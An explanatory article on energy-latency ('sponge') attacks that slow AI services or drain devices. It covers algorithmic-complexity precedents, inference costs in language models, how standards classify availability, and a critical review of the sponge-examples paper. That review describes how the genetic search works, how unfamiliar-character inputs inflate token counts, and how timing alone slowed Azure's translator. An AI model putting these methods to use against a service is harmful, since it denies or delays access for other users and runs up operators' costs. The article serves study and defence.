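# Energy and latency attacks on neural networks: availability as a security goal for AI services

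## The three security goals, and how a neural network spends time and energy

An energy-latency attack increases the energy or time a neural network uses. The attacker sends an input that looks ordinary, and is often no larger than other users' inputs, but takes the network far longer than usual to process. The answer may still be correct, but the service slows down, drains the device's battery or keeps other users waiting. Security researchers count this as a harm to availability, one of the three classic goals of computer security.

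The U.S. Code, in *§ 3552. Definitions*, defines the three security goals. Confidentiality means "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure". In an AI chat service, this means that one customer cannot read another's conversations. Integrity means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", so an outsider should not be able to alter the documents the service uses to answer questions. Availability means "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information", so customers get answers while they are still useful.

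NIST, the US standards agency, puts the same wording first in its glossary entry for *availability*. The glossary collects definitions from NIST's own publications and elsewhere. One variant requires service "within an acceptable period of time". Another lists unnecessary power consumption as a way to harm availability, along with flooded networks and wasted processor cycles. "Timely" is the important word for this subject. A server that loses no data and answers every question correctly, but two minutes late, has still failed for most purposes. In their survey of the field, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) consider an interactive assistant unusable if it takes thirty seconds to begin responding.

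NIST defines *denial of service (DoS)* as preventing authorized access or delaying time-critical operations, where "time-critical" can mean milliseconds or hours depending on the service. An attack can therefore qualify without crashing anything. A request that costs the operator fifty times the usual amount is not denial of service if users still get the service and no urgent work runs late.

### Floods and expensive requests

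The best-known way to deny a service is to flood it with more traffic than the victim's network links or servers can handle. The traffic usually comes from many machines at once, and it keeps legitimate requests from getting through. Cloudflare (2026), a company that filters traffic for other websites, stopped 935 floods of more than one terabit per second in the first half of 2026. Cloudflare (2026) later reported that floods of that size fell by nearly 69 percent in the third quarter from the quarter before, while bursts under ten minutes and one gigabit per second rose by 208 percent. Defenders mostly respond by limiting how many requests each sender may make, filtering out malformed packets and keeping spare capacity.

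Counting requests helps much less when a single request takes a lot of computation. *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (Crosby and Wallach, 2003) described attacks that exploit the gap between an algorithm's usual running time and its worst. The main target was the hash table, which programs use everywhere to look things up. A hash function turns each item into a number that determines which of many buckets holds it. When the items are spread evenly, each bucket holds very few and a lookup is nearly instant. But programmers usually choose the hash function for speed, and anyone who knows the function can compute thousands of different strings that all land in the same bucket. Before adding a new string, the program compares it with every string already in that bucket to check for duplicates. The second string needs one comparison and the third needs two, so *n* strings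 need about *n*²/2 in all.

For 90,000 strings, that comes to roughly four billion comparisons. Crosby and Wallach fed that many colliding strings, about two megabytes of text, to the programming language Perl, and inserting them took 6,506 seconds. A similar set of strings, built to collide in a different version of Perl, took under two seconds. Finding the collisions beforehand took about an hour of computing.

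They also attacked Bro, a program that monitors a network for intruders. Bro could normally handle about 400 kilobits of connection requests per second, so a crude flood would have to exceed that rate to overwhelm it. Carefully chosen packets made Bro drop 71 percent of its traffic at only 16 kilobits per second, one twenty-fifth of that rate. The attacks had less effect on other targets. Colliding addresses added only about 1.7 milliseconds to each request to Squid, a web cache, and the researchers conceded that this was no "smoking gun".

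Regular expressions, the patterns programs use to search text, have a similar weakness. Many matching engines try one way of fitting the pattern to the text, then go back and try another if that fails. Graham-Cumming (2019), in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, counted the steps for a pattern that amounts to "anything, then anything, then an equals sign, then anything". Matching took 23 steps for a text with one character after the equals sign, 33 for a text with two, and 555 for a text with twenty. The number of steps grows with the square of the length. Bhuiyan, Çakar and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, give an example of a pattern for which the work grows exponentially.

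A firewall rule containing such a pattern exhausted the processors that served web traffic across Cloudflare's worldwide network, and took the service down for 27 minutes. One of the company's own engineers had written the pattern, and ordinary traffic triggered it without any attack. Bhuiyan and colleagues point out that a 2016 outage at Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, was not an attack either. Their review of 35 papers found almost no studies testing whether an outsider can use a slow pattern against a real system. Many engines now have defences. The outages are good evidence that slow matching can stop a large service, but weak evidence about what attackers can do.

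An attacker can target a battery-powered device by draining its battery. In *The Resurrecting Duckling*, Stajano and Anderson (1999) considered small wireless devices, such as a thermometer, that sleep most of the time to save power. A malicious user keeps sending legitimate requests only to drain the battery. Once it is empty, the attacker can stop and the device stays off. They called this "sleep deprivation torture".

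*Denial-of-Service Attacks on Battery-powered Mobile Computers* (Martin, Hsiao and colleagues, 2004) estimated that an attacker could cut the battery life of the handheld computers of the day by a factor of 30 to 280. That range is the ratio of a device's power when awake to its power when asleep, so it assumes that the device would sleep all the time without the attack and that the attack keeps it awake all the time. Real devices wake occasionally, and if a device is normally awake 0.35 percent of the time, the paper's own figure, the same formula gives a factor of about 27 to 142. Even a factor of 27 would reduce a month of battery life to about a day.

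In one of their methods, which closely resembles an attack on a neural network, the attacker leaves the victim's program unchanged but gives it data that makes it use an abnormal amount of power. Gu and colleagues likewise class latency attacks as algorithmic-complexity attacks on neural networks, except that the computation-heavy path is inside a trained model and no programmer wrote it.

### What a forward pass costs

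Inference is the use of a trained network. A network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds up the products and passes the results to the next layer. One computation through all the layers, from input to output, is called a forward pass.

*Sponge Examples*, by Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, introduced inputs crafted to make a network use as much energy or time as possible. It attributes the energy of a forward pass mainly to the number of arithmetic operations and the number of memory accesses. Memory accesses matter because the weights of a large model sit in memory chips outside the arithmetic units, and the processor has to fetch them. When the processor spends most of its time waiting for data, a little extra arithmetic adds almost no time, so a count of operations is only a rough guide to delay.

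Energy is power multiplied by time. A processor that draws 300 watts for two seconds uses 600 joules. Longer computations therefore tend to use more energy, but time and energy do not always rise together. Some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so they use more energy on an input that produces fewer zeros inside the network. Ordinary graphics processors generally do not skip arbitrary zeros, so the same input may not change their energy use.

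For many networks, the time and energy a pass takes hardly depend on the content of the input. A simple photo classifier does the same multiplications for a cat as for a truck, so an attacker can do little to slow it down. Networks are more vulnerable when the amount of work depends on the content. An object detector, for example, proposes many candidate boxes and then removes the overlapping ones. This second step, called non-maximum suppression, takes longer when there are more candidates. Some networks stop early when an input looks easy, which an attacker can prevent by making it look hard. Gu and colleagues call the shared pattern intermediate-work amplification, meaning that an input of ordinary size creates an unusually large number of things to process partway through the computation. In a language model, those things are mostly tokens.

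### How a language model writes an answer

The system first tokenises the user's text, splitting it into words or parts of words called tokens, because the model works on tokens rather than letters. Common strings get their own token, and rare ones are split into several. Shumailov and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The 16-letter word "athazagoraphobia" becomes 4 tokens. With one letter mistyped it becomes 7, and a 16-character string chosen to produce many tokens becomes 16. A limit on the number of characters therefore only partly limits the amount of work.

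Next the model reads the prompt. It can process all the tokens together because they are all available from the start. In each layer, an operation called attention relates every token to the ones before it, and the number of such pairs grows with the square of the prompt's length. At the end, the model has a probability for every token that could come next, and the system picks one as the first token of the answer.

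The model generates the rest of the answer one token per pass. The system appends each new token to the text and runs the network again to get the next one, so an answer of 400 tokens takes about 400 passes. In plain generation these passes cannot run in parallel, because each depends on the token from the previous one. Generation stops when the model produces a special end-of-sequence token or the text reaches a limit set by the operator. Nobody knows the answer's length in advance, because it depends on what the model generates, which the prompt influences.

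A naive implementation would also repeat all the work on the earlier text in every pass. Servers avoid this with the KV cache, which stores intermediate results (called keys and values) for every token of a running request. Each pass then computes results only for the newest token and reads the rest from the cache. Because it must read the whole cache, a pass gets somewhat slower as the text grows. Gu and colleagues note that moving data in memory often accounts for most of the time.

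The cache also uses a lot of memory. Suppose a model has 32 layers, and each layer stores a key and a value for every token, each made up of 1,024 numbers at two bytes per number. That makes 2 × 32 × 1,024 × 2 = 131,072 bytes for one token, and about 655 megabytes for 5,000 tokens. The memory stays occupied until the request finishes.

Services usually process requests in batches, because fetching the weights takes much of the time in each writing pass and one fetch can serve many requests. In the simplest arrangement, the whole batch starts together, and new requests wait until the longest answer is finished. Continuous batching avoids this wait by admitting a new request whenever a running one finishes. The requests in a batch share the processor and its memory, so one user's long answer can affect another user.

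### Measuring a slowdown

Latency is the time from sending a request to receiving the complete answer. Time to first token is the delay before the user sees the first piece of the answer. Throughput is the amount of work a service completes per unit of time, measured in requests or tokens. Gu and colleagues also recommend goodput, which counts only useful requests that finish successfully, because a server can be busy generating text for an attacker.

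To express how much an attack raises a cost, researchers use the amplification factor. Gu and colleagues define it, for any measured quantity M, as

amplification factor = M(attack input) ÷ median of M over comparable ordinary inputs

Take two requests with prompts of 100 tokens each. One produces an answer of 100 tokens, the other an answer of 5,000. Assume that the server needs 0.2 seconds to read either prompt and a constant 0.02 seconds to write each token, and that it draws 300 watts throughout. These figures are for illustration only. With the first request as the sole ordinary input, the results are:

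| Quantity measured | 100-token answer | 5,000-token answer | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 0.22 s | 0.22 s | 1 |
| Tokens written | 100 | 5,000 | 50 |
| Total time | 2.2 s | 100.2 s | about 46 |
| Energy | 660 J | 30,060 J | about 46 |
| Cache use while writing (tokens held × seconds) | 300 | 260,000 | about 870 |

The same request has a factor of 1 for time to first token and 870 for cache use, so an operator who watches only time to first token would see nothing wrong. Cache use rises fastest because the long request holds more memory and holds it for longer. The assumption of constant time per token understates the time needed for the long answer, because its later passes would be slower.

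The choice of ordinary inputs matters just as much. If the ordinary request had been a yes-or-no question with a one-token answer, the same attack would have had a factor of 5,000 for tokens written. Gu and colleagues therefore ask for comparison inputs to be run with the same model, settings, hardware and load, and they warn against choosing those inputs by the quantity under attack. They also want the factor reported with the attacker's own effort, which most papers leave out.

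Averages obscure this kind of problem, so operators look at tail latency, the latency of the slowest few requests. They state it in percentiles. P99, for example, is the time within which 99 percent of requests finish. If 97 of 100 requests in the example take 2.2 seconds and three take 100.2, and none delays another, the mean is about 5 seconds, P50 and P95 are both 2.2 seconds, and P99 is 100.2 seconds. On a shared server, a more useful measure is how much the P99 of ordinary users' requests alone rises when the attacker's requests run alongside them.

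What an attacker can do also depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how a small change to the input would change the time or energy used. Crosby and Wallach similarly assumed that an attacker of ordinary software can read its source code. With black-box access, the attacker sees only inputs, outputs and timing. That rules out direct calculation, but the attacker can develop an input on a similar model and hope it also works on the target, or send many variants and keep the one that uses the most time or energy. Some services report the number of tokens used with every answer, which makes the search easier. Where a service reports nothing, measuring response times may be enough, and Gu and colleagues cite black-box attacks that rely on timing alone.

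## What "availability" has meant in machine-learning security, and why computing cost was overlooked

*Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 attacks that increase the time or energy neural networks use, none from before 2020. According to the paper, researchers had spent the previous decade on integrity and confidentiality, and nobody fully considered all three security goals, including availability, for neural networks until Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples.

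That claim is roughly right about experiments but too strong about ideas. Security researchers had written about availability attacks on machine learning since at least 2006, and by 2010 one group had described how an attacker might slow down a spam filter. But "availability attack" usually meant making a system wrong so often that people stopped using it.

### Availability as too many errors

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues sorted attacks on learning systems into types. Their running example was a program that labels network events as normal or as intrusions. In their terms, an integrity attack makes the program label an intrusion as normal (a false negative). An availability attack causes "so many classification errors", both false negatives and false positives (alarms over harmless traffic), that the system becomes "effectively unusable". They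 worried that administrators would then switch the program off. They mentioned in passing that a learner might "fail because of denial of service", but their definition of availability left this out.

Four years later, *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) tied availability more closely to false positives, defining availability attacks as those that "cause denial of service, usually via false positives". This definition is sensible for a filter, since a person whose legitimate email disappears into the spam folder has lost the service. The word "usually" allowed for other causes. In one of the paper's examples, which requires no misclassified mail, a spammer forges the victim's address as the sender of a huge mailing, and the bounced messages and angry replies bury the victim's real mail.

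Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, had meanwhile shown how little an error-based attack needs. Their target was SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes learns from messages already labelled as spam or legitimate. Apart from a correction for rare words, it scores each word like this:

score = share of spam containing the word ÷ (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

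The filter gives each word a score between 0 and 1, with scores near 1 indicating spam and scores near 0 indicating legitimate mail. It classifies a message by combining the scores of its most telling words. The attacker sends emails that contain an entire dictionary. Since these emails really are spam, the filter trains on them as spam, which raises the scores of ordinary words.

The experiment used a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages. In a set that size, a word that appeared in 2 spam messages and 20 legitimate ones would have a spam score of about 0.09. Adding 101 attack emails that all contain the word would raise its score to about 0.83, and the same would happen to thousands of other words at once. Nelson and colleagues found that 101 such emails, about 1 percent of the training set, made the filter misjudge so much legitimate mail that most users would gain nothing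 by keeping the filter.

Barreno and colleagues imagined a different kind of attack in 2010. Spammers had begun to hide their text inside images, and some filters responded by analysing the images, which takes much longer than analysing text. An attacker could send many emails with images so that the extra processing delays or even blocks other people's mail.

Suppose a mail filter takes 0.01 seconds to check a text email and 1 second to check an image email. If it checks one email at a time and 50 text emails arrive every second, it is busy half the time. If an attacker adds one image email per second, 1.5 seconds of work arrives every second, and after an hour a new email has to wait about half an hour. In this made-up example, email can be half an hour late even if the filter classifies every message correctly.

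| | Emails full of dictionary words | Emails with images |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to users | Legitimate mail goes to the spam folder | Legitimate mail arrives late |
| Accuracy on test messages | Collapses | Stays the same |
| Waiting time | Stays about the same | Grows for as long as the attack lasts |
| After the attacker stops | The filter stays bad until someone retrains it on clean mail | The delay ends once the server clears the backlog |
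| A defence that helps | Testing an email's effect before training on it | Limiting the processing time per message |

The defence Nelson and colleagues proposed against dictionary emails would not stop the images, and a time limit would not keep the emails from mistraining a filter.

The dictionary attack also increases the computation needed for training. With 204 attack emails, built from 90,000 common words, the attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as the whole original training set, so SpamBayes would have to process more than seven times as much text the next time it trained. Nelson and colleagues mentioned the extra text because it might reveal the attack, but they measured the damage by how much mail was misclassified.

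### Speed enters the definition

*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, a 2016 paper by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, gave a broader definition. It described availability attacks as attempts to reduce the quality of a model's outputs, its performance (such as speed) or access to it (as in denial of service). An energy-latency attack fits this definition, at least if it slows the system down.

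But the attacks they discussed were mostly of the older kind. For example, an attacker might want to make a self-driving car behave erratically. Most availability attacks they knew of corrupted the model, often through its training data. They did describe one denial of service caused by a single input, an image that makes a car stop immediately and block the highway. The harm there comes from the model's output, which may arrive as fast as ever. Their table of attacks on trained models has columns for integrity and privacy but none for availability, and the 2018 version of the survey has the same columns.

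Nicolas Papernot and his co-authors also wrote that availability is "ill defined for a model in isolation" and makes sense only for the whole system, which helps explain why computing cost was overlooked. The point is fair, because whether an answer is late depends on who is waiting for it and what else the server is doing. But the time and energy a model uses on an input can be well defined once the hardware is fixed, so the remark doesn't justify leaving computing cost unmeasured. Papernot, the lead author, later co-wrote the sponge paper.

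The older meaning was still in use in 2018. *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's history of the field's first decade, describes an availability violation broadly, as compromising the normal functions that legitimate users rely on. In its summary table, however, availability attacks are "misclassifications that compromise normal system operation". The table separates attackers who can change the training data from those who can only choose inputs for a finished model. Under availability, it lists poisoning that maximises errors for the first group and has only a dash for the second. Biggio and Roli called the table a simplified list of the main attacks, so the dash suggests that these two leading researchers knew of no important example, not that they thought such an attack impossible.

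The 2006 paper and the 2018 table define an availability attack as one that causes so many errors that the system becomes useless. The 2010 definition is nearly the same. The 2016 survey used a broader definition that included slowness, but it gave no example of a slowed model.

### Who was first

Shumailov and colleagues described sponge examples as "to our knowledge, the first denial-of-service attack" on the machine-learning components of a system. Their paper appeared at a conference in 2021, but a table of attacks compiled by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues lists two published in 2020. One, ILFO, makes a network that normally skips some of its layers use more of them. The other, by Krithivasan and colleagues, leaves fewer zeros inside the network for the hardware to skip.

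The order changes if the papers are ranked by when people could first read them. Shumailov and colleagues posted a version online in early June 2020. ILFO appeared at CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, in mid-June, and Krithivasan and colleagues posted their paper at about the same time. CVPR's submission deadline had been the previous November, so the ILFO team very likely did their work first. Three groups seem to have arrived at similar ideas within months of each other.

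How much this weakens the claim depends on what counts as denial of service. ILFO and the attack by Krithivasan and colleagues make image classifiers use more energy, and both require a model's parameters to build the inputs. Extra energy use on a plugged-in server doesn't by itself keep anyone from getting an answer. On a phone it may drain the battery, which Stajano and Anderson treated as denial of service in 1999. On that view, ILFO probably deserves at least an equal share of the credit.

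The narrower claim is better supported. Shumailov and colleagues also attacked language models, could build their inputs from timing measurements alone, and slowed down a public translation service. In the survey's table, theirs is the earliest attack that needs only black-box access. It is also much closer to what most people mean by denial of service than making a classifier use more of its layers.

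None of the three groups was the first to have the general idea. Crosby and Wallach showed in 2003 that a few well-chosen inputs can exhaust ordinary software, and the image-spam scenario of 2010 applied similar reasoning to a machine-learning system. That scenario stayed hypothetical, however, and relied on sending many emails that obviously required a lot of computation. The new part in 2020 was the search for inputs that look no bigger than others but require much more computation from a neural network.

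### Why nobody measured it earlier

Nobody seems to have studied this question directly. A few remarks in research papers document parts of the history, and there are some plausible guesses about the causes.

Only one explanation comes from people who noticed the gap at the time. Barreno and colleagues wrote in 2010 that availability attacks on a system's learning components were uncommon when the attacker had no control over training. They suspected that an attacker who wanted to deny service would find other routes "more fruitful". The obvious alternative is to flood the system with requests. This reasoning fits the systems they had in mind, such as SpamBayes, which adds up word scores. That takes almost no time, so an attacker would gain little from making one message somewhat slower to check. The argument gets weaker as models grow, because each request takes more computation. That last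 point is an inference, but Shumailov and colleagues did cite the growing energy demand of neural networks as a reason to study the problem.

A related explanation is that machine-learning researchers left denial of service to the people who defend networks. There is good evidence that they paid it little attention. Shumailov and colleagues wrote that such attacks were well known in networking but "overlooked so far in ML". *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) also describes them as neglected for neural networks, but it builds on the sponge paper, so it is hardly an independent account. Neither paper documents why researchers neglected these attacks, though Papernot and colleagues' remark about models in isolation hints at a reason. Someone who tests a model alone on a fixed set of images has no other users to keep waiting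 and may well regard delays as the operator's problem, but none of these papers gives that as the reason.

Another, more technical reason may be that for a long time there was little to attack, because many early targets were classifiers that did nearly the same work on every input. Papernot and colleagues noted in 2016 that most research on attacks dealt with classification. Gu and colleagues describe a later shift from networks that use a fixed amount of computation to networks that adapt their work to the input. Some stop early on easy inputs, some drop parts of an image, and some send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. These methods reduce average computation but leave a higher maximum that an attacker can try to trigger. Eight of the 25 attacks in the table by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, including ILFO, target networks that skip layers, stop early or drop tokens.

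The shift is well documented, but that it explains the timing is an inference, and it fits some networks better than others. In 2016, Google Translate began using neural networks that write a translation piece by piece, so a public system with a variable amount of work existed four years before the sponge paper. Object detectors are a clearer counterexample. Many had relied on non-maximum suppression, whose running time varies, since well before 2020, yet the earliest attacks on that step in the survey's table are from 2023. If opportunity were enough, those attacks should have come sooner.

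What researchers measured probably matters more here. Papernot and colleagues called integrity "the center of attention for most performance metrics used", with accuracy as their example. Gu and colleagues point out that checking only answer quality may miss an attack that leaves the answer unchanged. A researcher who ran such an input through a standard accuracy test could see a perfect score and overlook the extra computation.

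Shumailov and colleagues say that the designers of graphics processors and special-purpose chips focused on average time and energy use. They add that cloud companies could model the average efficiency of their hardware and charge per query instead of per unit of energy. The average is often the right number for planning capacity or setting prices, but it is a poor guide to how much time or energy the most demanding input would take. Security researchers were used to looking for the worst input, and hardware designers were used to measuring time and energy. The problem was probably overlooked because finding it required both habits, though this too is a reconstruction after the fact.

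The error-based definitions seem to have been a smaller factor in the neglect of computing cost. A student who learned the field from the 2006 paper or from Biggio and Roli's table would have had no reason to measure running time. But the 2016 definition included speed, and no one published an attack on speed for another four years. The narrow definitions may also have resulted from the neglect, since researchers can define a word narrowly because they know of only one kind of example.

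The weakest explanation for why computing cost was overlooked is that energy was hard to measure. None of the papers offers this reason, and it could explain only why researchers overlooked energy, not latency. Anyone can time a response, and the black-box version of the sponge attack needed no other measurement. The explanation does have some truth for energy. Shumailov and colleagues used a simulator to study chips that skip multiplications by zero, and Wang and colleagues later objected that results from desktop hardware and that simulator don't carry over to phones.

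Researchers most likely overlooked computing demands at first because classifiers used little computation, and a nearly fixed amount of it, and then didn't return to the question when networks changed because they were used to measuring accuracy. Saying this with much confidence would require interviews with the researchers involved or a systematic search of the papers from 2010 to 2020.

### How standards, catalogues and law classify the threat now

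When Shumailov and colleagues wrote their paper, NIST had a draft classification of attacks on machine learning that mentioned availability but gave no examples of attacks. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, lists energy-latency attacks under a goal called availability breakdown. In a presentation, NIST defines this goal as disrupting "the timely and reliable access to model", which is almost the wording of the US Code, with "model" in place of "information".

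The same category includes poisoning that ruins a model's accuracy, so NIST has kept the older meaning of availability alongside the newer one, and it gives the older one more space. According to the OECD's summary, the part on predictive AI, such as classifiers, covers evasion (inputs that cause a wrong answer), poisoning and privacy attacks, and pairs each category with defences. Energy-latency attacks have an official name and a place in the classification, but no main heading of their own.

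Developers of chatbots and similar products are more likely to consult a list from OWASP, a community that publishes free security guidance. On September 2, 2026, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced the latest edition of its Top 10 for applications built on language models. OWASP calls the threat "unbounded consumption". It introduced this name in the 2025 edition, when it expanded an earlier entry on denial of service (Tenable, *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*). The expanded entry includes denial of wallet, an attack that runs up the operator's bill while the service stays online.

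SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists unbounded consumption sixth, up from tenth in 2025. Invicti, a security company, reports that the 2026 entry centres on cost asymmetry, meaning that a request can cost the attacker far less than it costs the operator, and on reasoning models as a drain on resources. The higher rank does not measure how often attacks happen. Invicti's account refers to both a vote and a record of incidents, and indicates that the two fully agreed on only one entry, the disclosure of sensitive information.

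OWASP separates the two meanings of availability that NIST keeps together. It has one entry for data and model poisoning, which would cover a dictionary attack on a spam filter, and another for unbounded consumption, which would cover a flood of images that take a lot of computation to process.

MITRE ATLAS, the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, makes a similar distinction. Its entry on denial of AI service covers both floods of requests and inputs crafted to require a lot of useless computation. Its entry on cost harvesting covers queries that raise the victim's operating costs, and mentions sponge examples. A separate entry, on eroding the model's integrity, covers attacks that wear down trust in a system by making it perform badly. What Barreno and colleagues would have called an availability attack in 2006 is therefore closer to an integrity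 attack in this catalogue.

The European Union's AI Act is less explicit about availability. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fifth paragraph lists the AI-specific threats that providers must address where appropriate: data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause a mistake, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. As adopted in 2024, the list doesn't include availability attacks or denial of service, and an input that produces the right answer very slowly doesn't clearly fit any of the items.

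Such an attack may still fall under the article. The list states what countermeasures must include, so it need not be complete. The same paragraph requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's "use, outputs or performance", and the Act defines performance as the system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. If a system must respond within a second to be useful, an attack that makes it take ten arguably alters its performance. This is an interpretation, and a provider who works only from the list of named threats could miss it.

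The EU's Cyber Resilience Act explicitly requires products with digital elements to protect the availability of essential functions, including against denial-of-service attacks. High-risk AI systems that fall under both this law and the EU's AI Act can meet the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15 by meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements.

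## Sponge examples: the experiment that made time and energy a target

The energy-latency attacks that NIST and MITRE now list go back largely to one paper by six researchers in Cambridge and Toronto. Shumailov and colleagues observed that two inputs of the same size can cost a neural network very different amounts of time and energy. They called this difference the energy-latency gap and argued that it is a security problem. Their argument comes down to four premises:

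1. Inputs of equal size can differ greatly in the time and energy they use.
2. An outsider can find the costly ones.
3. The extra cost can deny people the service.
4. Limiting the number of requests does not prevent this.

### Where the gap comes from

The paper proposes two sources. The first, which it calls computation dimensions, is the amount of text a language model has to process. Unfamiliar or misspelt words in the input split into more tokens, as "athazagoraphobia" did, and a longer translation takes more passes through the network. The paper estimates the work as the number of input tokens times the number of output tokens, with further factors for the lists of numbers that represent each token. An attacker who triples the input tokens and makes the output ten times longer, without adding characters to the request, raises the estimate thirtyfold.

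The other proposed source is activation sparsity. Activations are the intermediate results that one layer of a network passes to the next. Many image networks put them through a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Activation sparsity is the share of activations that are zero. A chip that skips multiplications by zero also avoids fetching the zeros from memory. An input that produces fewer zeros reduces these savings.

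To work out what an attacker can influence, Shumailov and colleagues start from the physics of a chip:

energy = (static power + dynamic power) × time

A chip draws static power even when idle, and this power rises with temperature. Dynamic power depends on how much of the chip is switching, its voltage and its clock frequency. Someone who can only send inputs directly influences how much of the chip is active and for how long, which indirectly changes its temperature and frequency. For example, an overheated chip slows itself down, and the researchers found that a task then used more energy in total because it took so much longer.

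### How to find a costly input

The paper covers a white-box attacker and two kinds of black-box attacker. An interactive attacker can send unlimited queries and measure the time or energy each one takes. A blind attacker can't measure anything and has to reuse inputs found to take a lot of time or energy on another model.

The researchers tested these attackers on an Intel server processor, an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) and a simulated chip that skips zeros. The simulator counts operations and memory accesses and assigns an amount of energy to each. It assumes that a multiplication uses 3.7 picojoules and that fetching one number from main memory uses 1,950, about 500 times as much. Its results therefore depend heavily on how often it assumes the chip accesses main memory.

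The main method was a genetic search. It starts with a pool of random inputs and measures how demanding each one is to process. It keeps the most demanding tenth, combines pairs of them, makes some random changes and repeats. The black-box version measures real time or energy, while the white-box version estimates the number of operations from the model's internals. Most searches stopped improving much after about 100 rounds. Energy was a more stable measure than time, which depends more on the state of the hardware.

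For image networks, a white-box attacker can also calculate which small changes to the pixels would help. Shumailov and colleagues had the computer minimise

−∑ ‖a‖₂, summed over all layers

where *a* is the list of a layer's activations and ‖a‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Minimising the negative of this sum makes the activations as large as possible overall, and the hope is that fewer of them will then be zero.

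This objective is flawed because it rewards large activations, while the work done by a chip that skips zeros depends only on how many activations are nonzero. In a layer with four activations, the values 3, 0, 0, 0 give a norm of 3, and the values 1, 1, 1, 1 give a norm of 2. The first list scores higher, though the chip would do only a quarter as much work on it. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022), Cinà, Demontis and colleagues tried the same objective in a related attack that tampers with a model during training. The resulting networks mostly used no more energy than untouched ones, and the team judged the norm unsuitable for that purpose. The objective did work a little at inference time, as the image results below indicate, but a better one might have done more.

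### Results on language models

The effect was largest on models that process text. The table lists GPU energy use, in millijoules, for some of the white-box tests. The translation tests, named after the WMT translation competitions, used inputs of length 15, and the two comprehension tests used inputs of length 50.

| Task | Ordinary text | Random characters | Sponge example | Energy factor | Time factor |
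|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German (WMT16) | 8,574 | 13,294 | 238,677 | 27.8 | 24.2 |
| English to German (WMT18) | 28,394 | 38,494 | 874,863 | 30.8 | 26.5 |
| English to Russian (WMT19) | 33,181 | 91,513 | 876,941 | 26.4 | 22.9 |
| English to French (WMT14) | 9,492 | 25,773 | 40,976 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 6,003 | 81,017 | 159,925 | 26.6 | 20.6 |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 3,385 | 6,311 | 6,989 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

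In the WMT16 test, an ordinary sentence took about 0.09 seconds and a sponge example about 2.1. (The paper's table labels these times as milliseconds, but they must be seconds, since using 8.6 joules in 0.09 milliseconds would mean that the GPU drew 95 kilowatts.)

These results are strong evidence for the first premise, that inputs of equal size can differ greatly in the time and energy they take to process. But the abstract's claim that sponge examples "frequently" increase time and energy by a factor of 30 is generous. Of the 13 combinations of task and input length in the full results, one reached a factor of 30 for GPU energy, four exceeded 25, and six stayed below 2.2. The paper attributes the differences to task and model without further explanation.

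The exact factors also call for some caution, and "dozens of times" is about as precise as a summary should be. A separate run on the WMT16 model gave a factor of 41 instead of 28, mostly because ordinary sentences used 6,356 millijoules rather than 8,574. The researchers also report that time and energy sometimes varied by up to a factor of ten between two servers with similar configurations.

The largest factors most likely come from sponge examples that made the model write until the software cut it off, in which case they mainly reflect how high the limit on output length was set. In the WMT16 test on the simulated chip, ordinary sentences used 1,572 millijoules on average, with a standard deviation of 302, while sponge examples averaged 48,446, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Energy use would hardly be so uniform if the translations varied in length. Nearly identical inputs could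 also produce such a small spread, but a shared limit better explains why the three translation models with the largest factors all ended up between 47,931 and 49,618 millijoules. The English-French model, on which the attack had far less effect, shows no such ceiling. Later attacks on language models target output length directly.

Processing random characters took 13.5 times as much energy as processing ordinary text on the pronoun task and 2.8 times as much on English-to-Russian translation, because the tokeniser splits unfamiliar strings into many pieces. An attacker who wants only a modest increase doesn't need to search for inputs or know anything about the model.

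Shumailov and colleagues took sponge examples found on the WMT16 model and sent them to the other three translation models, which raised GPU energy by factors of 1.8 to 2.8. They count this as successful transfer between models, but random characters had raised the energy of the same three models by factors of 1.4 to 2.8 in the other experiment. On two of the three, the evolved inputs did about as well as random characters. The baselines come from different runs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the transferred effect comes from unfamiliar spelling. The second premise, that an outsider can find inputs that raise energy use or latency, therefore depends mostly on the attacker who can query the target and time it, rather than on the blind attacker.

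### The Azure translator

The researchers tried that attacker on a live commercial service, Microsoft's Azure translator, without knowing anything about its architecture or training data. They fixed the input at 50 characters and ran the genetic search four times, each with a pool of 500 inputs and 50 rounds, guided only by response times. According to the paper, ordinary text took about 1 millisecond and the worst inputs took up to about 6 seconds, a factor of 6,000. All four runs found very slow inputs, and the service returned translations thousands of characters long. It gave these translations confidence scores above 0.9, so a filter that looked for low confidence would have missed them.

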